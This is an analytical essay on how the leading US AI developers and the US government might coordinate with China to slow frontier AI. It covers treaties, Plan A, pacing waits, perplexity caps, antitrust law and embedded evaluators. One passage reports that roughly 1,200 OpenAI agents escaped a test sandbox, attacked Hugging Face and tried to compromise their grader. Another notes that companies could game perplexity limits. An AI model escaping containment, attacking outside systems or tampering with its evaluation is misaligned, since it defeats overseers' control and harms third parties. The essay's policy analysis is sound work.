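Suppose a completed deal is worth 10 to each side, no deal is worth 0, and a side that goes first loses 20 if the other doesn't follow. If *p* is the chance that the other side follows, going first is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. If both governments put *p* at one half, neither will go first, even though both want the deal. Dividing the exchange into four matched steps limits the possible loss to 5, and going first then makes sense when *p* is above one third.

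Matching the two sides' steps was difficult in 1946 because American scientists could have built new bombs after giving up the old ones, but the Soviet Union could not have made the locations of its factories secret again. The two sides also disagreed about inspections. In 1948 the Soviet government proposed bringing a ban and a control agreement into force at the same time, but Western governments still refused because they thought the inspections it offered were too weak.

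The dispute over the veto was also about who would control enforcement. The Soviet Union had one ally on a commission of 12, so it could expect to lose any vote on whether someone had broken the rules.

### Was the offer sincere?

Sceptics can cite Acheson, who helped write the original plan. He later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment added nothing useful and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. The United States also tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, less than three weeks after making its offer. That month Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

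Defenders reply that Stalin would have rejected any version. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and his spies had already supplied much of the information it needed. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway describes Stalin as wanting his own bomb and seeing the American plan as an attempt to preserve a monopoly.

Barton Bernstein, another historian, argued in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. This seems the best explanation, because it doesn't depend on guessing motives. A sincere president and a cynical one would both have wanted to keep the bombs until the controls worked, so the demand to keep them is little evidence of sincerity either way. The attack on the veto is better evidence of insincerity, since no treaty clause could have made it safe to punish a great power.

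The United States had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, so the lead it was offering to give up was mostly one it expected to build. Much the same would be true of an American offer to pool control of AI today.

### A joint halt

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the danger of losing control of AI, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which the four think could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement.

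The draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation, and GPT-5 took about 66 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At the per-chip rate used earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. One small hidden cluster would therefore pose little danger unless training methods improved a great deal. To prevent such improvements, the draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

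The MIRI researchers list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks. They think the lead is small, estimating that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They weigh this loss against a risk of human extinction that many experts put at around 10%, and consider even that risk unacceptable.

After signing the agreement, the United States would keep more than this admission suggests. Its existing models would still be the best, and China could not legally train models to match them, because even repeating the training run for Kimi K2 Thinking would exceed the limit. The United States would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead by using its larger supply of chips. It would also need China's agreement to resume training above the limit, since neither member of a two-member council can outvote the other.

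The remaining advantage would be worth less each year, because a lead of a few months means little after a decade. But if the agreement collapsed early, both countries would restart from roughly where they had stopped, and the United States would still have more chips. This is close to a freeze for the leader, so China would have the usual reasons to object to it. China might insist on catching up with the best American models before the ban began, or on free access to them, and either concession would end the United States' lead at the outset.

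China and the United States could not maintain the halt alone for long. The MIRI researchers expect that the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the two governments would have to bring in other countries by offering access to AI and security benefits to those that join and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

### Slower progress in public

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that both countries keep developing AI, but slowly and in public, an approach called Plan A. It describes a future in which governments adopt Plan A and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its forecasters see a 5 to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total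 catastrophe even if they do.

Under the plan, countries would declare their compute, stop all new training, negotiate for a long time and then resume under common rules, as the blogger hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that auditors from both countries could inspect. The forecasters expect governments to find at least 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the other 1.5%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

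Private companies would still train models and sell access to them. Both governments would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and by the same amount. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to control more powerful ones.

Under what the forecasters call total research transparency, companies would publish nearly all their AI research, including code, training methods and experiments, but keep model weights and customers' data private. Outside scientists could then look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. A researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* why this appeals to evaluators. When METR studied the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in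 advance, and for months only a small group could discuss the answers.

The same researcher notes that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China, and companies would have to give up very valuable secrets. The researcher therefore expects a more limited system of outside audits.

The leader would lose some of its lead even under secrecy. Plan A guesses that about 67% of progress in methods would leak to hidden projects under total transparency, about 47% if governments published only edited reports, and about 14% if they confined researchers and auditors to sealed sites. These rough guesses imply that publishing everything would shrink the lead much less than a comparison with perfect secrecy would suggest.

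### After a collapse

To deter cheating, each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them. American data centres would go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada. The chips would need regular coded permission from the rival to keep running. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The forecasters call the arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

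Forethought reports the shares of world compute that Plan A implies. The last column below applies Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute.

| | United States | China | Other countries | China's research speed compared with America's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% | 32% |
| Under the deal, in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 76% |
| After a collapse, if only stored chips survive | 80% | 8% | 12% | 32% |

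Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if the deal failed, things should more or less return to how they were before it. Destroying data centres could do this for compute, but China would keep everything American companies had published. The United States would have ten times as many chips but would have to rebuild its lead in methods from nothing. If Chinese laboratories again closed about 13% of the gap each month by copying, as in the earlier example based on Gan's paper, the United States would need about five months to regain half of the lead it could sustain.

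The threat of destruction might also fail. In Forethought's critique, Tom Davidson points out that a country that detected cheating would have to destroy its own data centres and its rival's, along with the chip factories and robots that could replace them. A government might hesitate for several days, and by then the cheater could have copied its models elsewhere.

Based on these figures, China would probably be more reluctant than the United States to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, destruction would cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. If China cheated, destruction would restore America's tenfold advantage. The arrangement therefore protects the leader better than the follower, which gives China a reason to reject it.

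The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry, that China might trigger the destruction on purpose because its economy would depend less on AI chips than America's would. Which danger is greater depends on whether China cares more about its share of the remaining compute or about how much each economy would lose.

### Many near-equals

If Plan A failed, the United States could face more than one close rival. Forethought warns that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would acquire the chips and software for a very fast intelligence explosion. Since close races discourage precautions, the deal's collapse could leave the world in more danger than before.

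Plan A aims for other companies and countries to catch up. Kokotajlo argued in the interview that it would be terrible for a few chief executives or one president to control all the most capable AI. Plan A also argues that transparency weakens the motive to race, because a company that had to publish a discovery could not keep the profit from it. It predicts that a secret project would be slow, since in its scenario such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

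The points about profit and secret projects apply only while the agreement lasts. If it collapsed, companies could hide new discoveries again, and the projects that mattered would be large and open. That leaves the argument about concentrated power, which is a reason to accept losing the lead rather than a reason to doubt that it would be lost. This argument will convince only people who fear a single winner more than a close race.

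Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of an AI takeover far more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance. He would like a version that keeps the present balance between the United States and China, but China might not support it. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, cites one commentator who thinks China might accept equality in AI but not a deal that formalizes American superiority, and another who expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both are right, Zvi thinks there are probably no terms the two countries could accept, unless the United States received a lot in return. He adds that peace treaties often look impossible until governments sign them.

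*Introducing Plan A* argues that China would sign because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Chinese leaders see themselves as losing, since China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. A Plan A co-author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But a country that wants a deal only when it is behind will lose interest once it is ahead, so the best time to sign may be when neither government is sure who will win.

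### Who settles disagreements

Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring chips but hardly any for deciding what the United States and China may do with them. In one scene from 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States.

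*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by raw power, and that neither government would expose its economy to destruction without knowing how they would resolve a disagreement. One of the proposal's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but thought even this loose arrangement was much better than none.

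The lack of rules matters more to the leader than this exchange suggests. If bargaining power settles disputes, the United States will have the most influence at the start, when it has ten times China's compute, and less each year as China catches up. It would therefore want to settle the most important rules before making concessions, while China would gain by leaving them open.

Other countries could also demand concessions. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have leverage and would bargain over access to technology and security guarantees. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centres that a foreign power would be entitled to destroy.

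### Starting at home

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Truman refused to go first, but the United States would risk less by doing so now. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States stopped, so a three-month slowdown would use up only part of the lead. The United States could also end the slowdown if China did nothing.

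Publishing research is a much riskier first step because nobody can reverse it. The United States would probably want to keep its methods secret until inspections were working, just as it wanted to keep its atomic bombs in 1946. China could object, as the Soviet Union did then, because it would be opening its data centres while American methods were still secret.

Delaying publication would let the two sides move in matched steps. American companies could start by publishing year-old methods, which would reveal fairly little to a rival only six to nine months behind. They could then shorten the delay to six months and later to zero as China admitted inspectors to more of its sites. If China stopped admitting them, the United States would still have its most recent methods.

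## When the leader is a company

Private companies own most of the models and methods that the United States would be withholding from China. They also compete with each other, so a company that slows down could lose its lead at home as well as abroad. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Dario Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the American AI companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

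### What a company can lose

A state that falls behind may fear coercion or attack, while a company loses customers, staff and investors, and at worst goes bankrupt. By Powell's reasoning, companies should care less about each other's gains than hostile states do. But a rival's extra sales pay for chips and researchers, so a temporary loss of customers can become a lasting disadvantage. Some investors hardly care which company wins. An index fund that owns shares in both benefits from their combined profits, so in Snidal's terms its *r* is −1.

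Unlike states, companies also have a government above them that can punish them for breaking a rule. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, advancing alone was worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual advance 2 and restraint alone 1. Suppose a regulator fines any company 1.5 for advancing, whatever its rival does. Advancing is then worth 2.5 against a rival that holds back and 0.5 against one that doesn't, while restraint is worth 3 and 1. Either way, each company does better by holding back, so neither has to trust the other. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, a fine of more than 2 has the same effect.

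No American regulator can fine a Chinese laboratory in this way. An American company that wants its Chinese competitors to slow down has to persuade its own government to negotiate.

### Amodei's conditions

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Licensed outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold, and the government could block dangerous ones. He also wanted democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Anthropic's own pledge to slow down at the time applied only if every rival did the same, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, so it required nothing of the company until the last rival agreed.

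An accident in July helped change Amodei's mind. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. In September he therefore committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did, but left limits on the pace of development to joint action.

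He set out four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. One of the higher levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on the American-Soviet limits on missiles. His two main conditions were that any deal seriously address verification and that the United States keep its export controls in the meantime. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead.

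By the end of November, Amodei was willing to act alone on a small scale. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, and may delay it further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large jump in ability, and to let regulators extend it.

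A rough calculation shows why he is more cautious about the longer wait. Suppose American companies need four months for each generation of models, and a Chinese rival works at the same speed but is eight months behind. If a 90-day wait added three months to every American generation, the rival would catch up in about 19 months. With a 60-day wait it would take two years, and with a 14-day wait six years. The American lead should shrink more slowly than this, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait and Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. Still, a company acting alone can try a two-week wait far more safely than it can adopt a three-month one.

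Amodei would address this problem by slowing China down with chip controls, better security and action against distillation. The New Indian Express objects that this is the wrong remedy in the race model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues. In that model, a follower that sprints while the leader pauses will stop once it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips does not increase that fear. The newspaper counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's September essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The objection is fair within the model, but fewer chips would also reduce a sprinting follower's chance of success.

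Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the order should be reversed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race. A company could not follow this advice for long unless its domestic rivals did too, and Lifland's plan depends on a government that has so far rejected it.

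### A limit on how well a model predicts

A few hours after Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods improved. To pass the first, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what their models were doing. Altman and Brockman complained that they had paused training of their most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing what standards other laboratories were following.

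Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. If it gave the fragments that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives three successive fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. The model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave the same fragments 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. No model can reach the perfect score of 1 on ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

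Researchers usually quote the logarithm of this number. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and puts recent models below 0.8. He has said that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over that period. Small changes on this scale can accompany very large changes in ability, so it is hard to know where to set a limit.

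Companies' perplexity scores are also hard to compare because companies split text into fragments differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single fragment and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it in two, gives each half a probability of 1/2 and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicted the word no better. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's way of splitting text, and reported 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies should eventually measure accuracy per unit of text instead, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

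Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures only the first phase of training. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from the later phases.

Mint's *Explained* lists the weaknesses Pachocki himself named. One is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit on perplexity would not restrict the later phases, so companies might put more effort into them.

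Companies could also game the measure. A company under a limit wants a worse score, so it could, for example, leave text like that in the test out of its training data and make up for this later. Altman and Brockman want other tests alongside perplexity, which would help, but those tests have the weakness Pachocki was trying to avoid, since developers cannot test for abilities that nobody has foreseen.

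Such a limit would restrict the leader more than its rivals. If the limit were 0.75, a company at 0.76 would have almost reached it, while Microsoft could keep improving from 0.819 until it had nearly caught up. A company that was unusually good at the later phases would also gain. OpenAI's proposal is therefore a real concession if OpenAI has the best-predicting model, and a much smaller one if its advantage lies elsewhere. Publishing the scores was already a small sacrifice because, as Pachocki acknowledged, they show competitors where OpenAI stands.

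### May rivals agree to slow down?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements among competitors. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to stop the other from taking their customers. If they agree not to build the models, each saves $10 billion, and their customers don't get a better model. A safety agreement could have the same terms as a cartel's agreement to do this. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

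Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss limits. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

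Similar public statements are weak evidence of a deal. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and in November Altman and Brockman still complained that they did not know other companies' standards. They had an interest in saying so because OpenAI is a defendant. But companies that had secretly agreed on a limit would have had little need to propose one in public.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Holland & Knight thinks gaps in existing law make government involvement, and possibly a new exemption, important. Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

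How much protection companies need depends on what they want to discuss. Guidance from regulators may be enough for companies to exchange safety tests, because this restricts nobody's output. A joint limit on training is much closer to what the law forbids. Legislation would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Amodei prefers legislation for the same reason.

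The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that they promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and a supervising board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord can't be enforced in court and sets no limit on training.

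### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have gone furthest in admitting outsiders. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November by admitting METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

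METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, shows how much an evaluator can learn. METR's staff interviewed employees and studied data on each phase of training, the division of computing power and the test results of unreleased models. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

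The public saw much less of the evidence. According to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR warned that outsiders would have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

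These redactions are a large part of why embedded evaluators take away so little of a leader's advantage over its rivals. The evaluators do not work for a competitor, they cannot stop a training run, and the company can sue them if they breach a contract by passing on its secrets. A government that admitted Chinese inspectors would have none of these protections. Some information still gets out, since every competitor now knows that Anthropic has sped up. METR also works inside both companies, so each has to trust METR not to share its secrets with the other.

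The accord's version of this oversight is looser. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient evaluator and still keep its promise.

### Do the rules protect the leaders?

Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, calling its warnings a "regulatory capture strategy". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford to follow Amodei's rules. A testing regime that costs $100 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company that earns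 $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. Its share price rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced a six-week delay in training. Investors did not regard the delay as a disaster, although some funds had to buy shares because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day.

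Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay directly, but the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal penalties. For that reason, techtrenches.dev, which is otherwise scornful of the announcement, accepts that the company did move something. The prospectus also gives sceptics some support. According to Zvi, it states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

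Anthropic can point to other decisions that put it at a disadvantage. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Amodei said the company held back its first Claude model for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. In 2026 it held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei thinks this used up much of its lead of several months. He also wants federal law to leave room for stricter state rules and to keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, positions that a company seeking protection would probably avoid. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his colleagues were sincere in their concern.

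OpenAI's record is also mixed. It paused training in July and again in September. But Brockman has been the biggest donor to a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry likes, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

Sincere people can still propose rules that help their own companies, so it is more useful to ask whom each measure would favour:

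| Measure | Who gives up most | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Companies with poor safety practices | Hardly anyone |
| Compulsory testing | Smaller developers that come under the rule | Large companies that already run such tests |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Companies that rely most on AI for research | Developers outside American law |
| A limit on perplexity | The company with the best-predicting model | Its rivals, and specialists in later training |
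| Tighter chip controls | Chinese developers and American chip sellers | American developers |

Compulsory testing and chip controls fit the suspicion best. A leader that wanted only to entrench itself would have little reason to propose the wait or the perplexity limit, because both would bind the leader first. Anthropic proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days but has adopted one of 14, and OpenAI has published its scores without committing to a particular limit.

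Lawmakers could weaken the case against compulsory testing by funding the tests with a levy on revenue. At 1%, the company with $10 billion in revenue would still pay $100 million, but the one with $500 million would pay $5 million.
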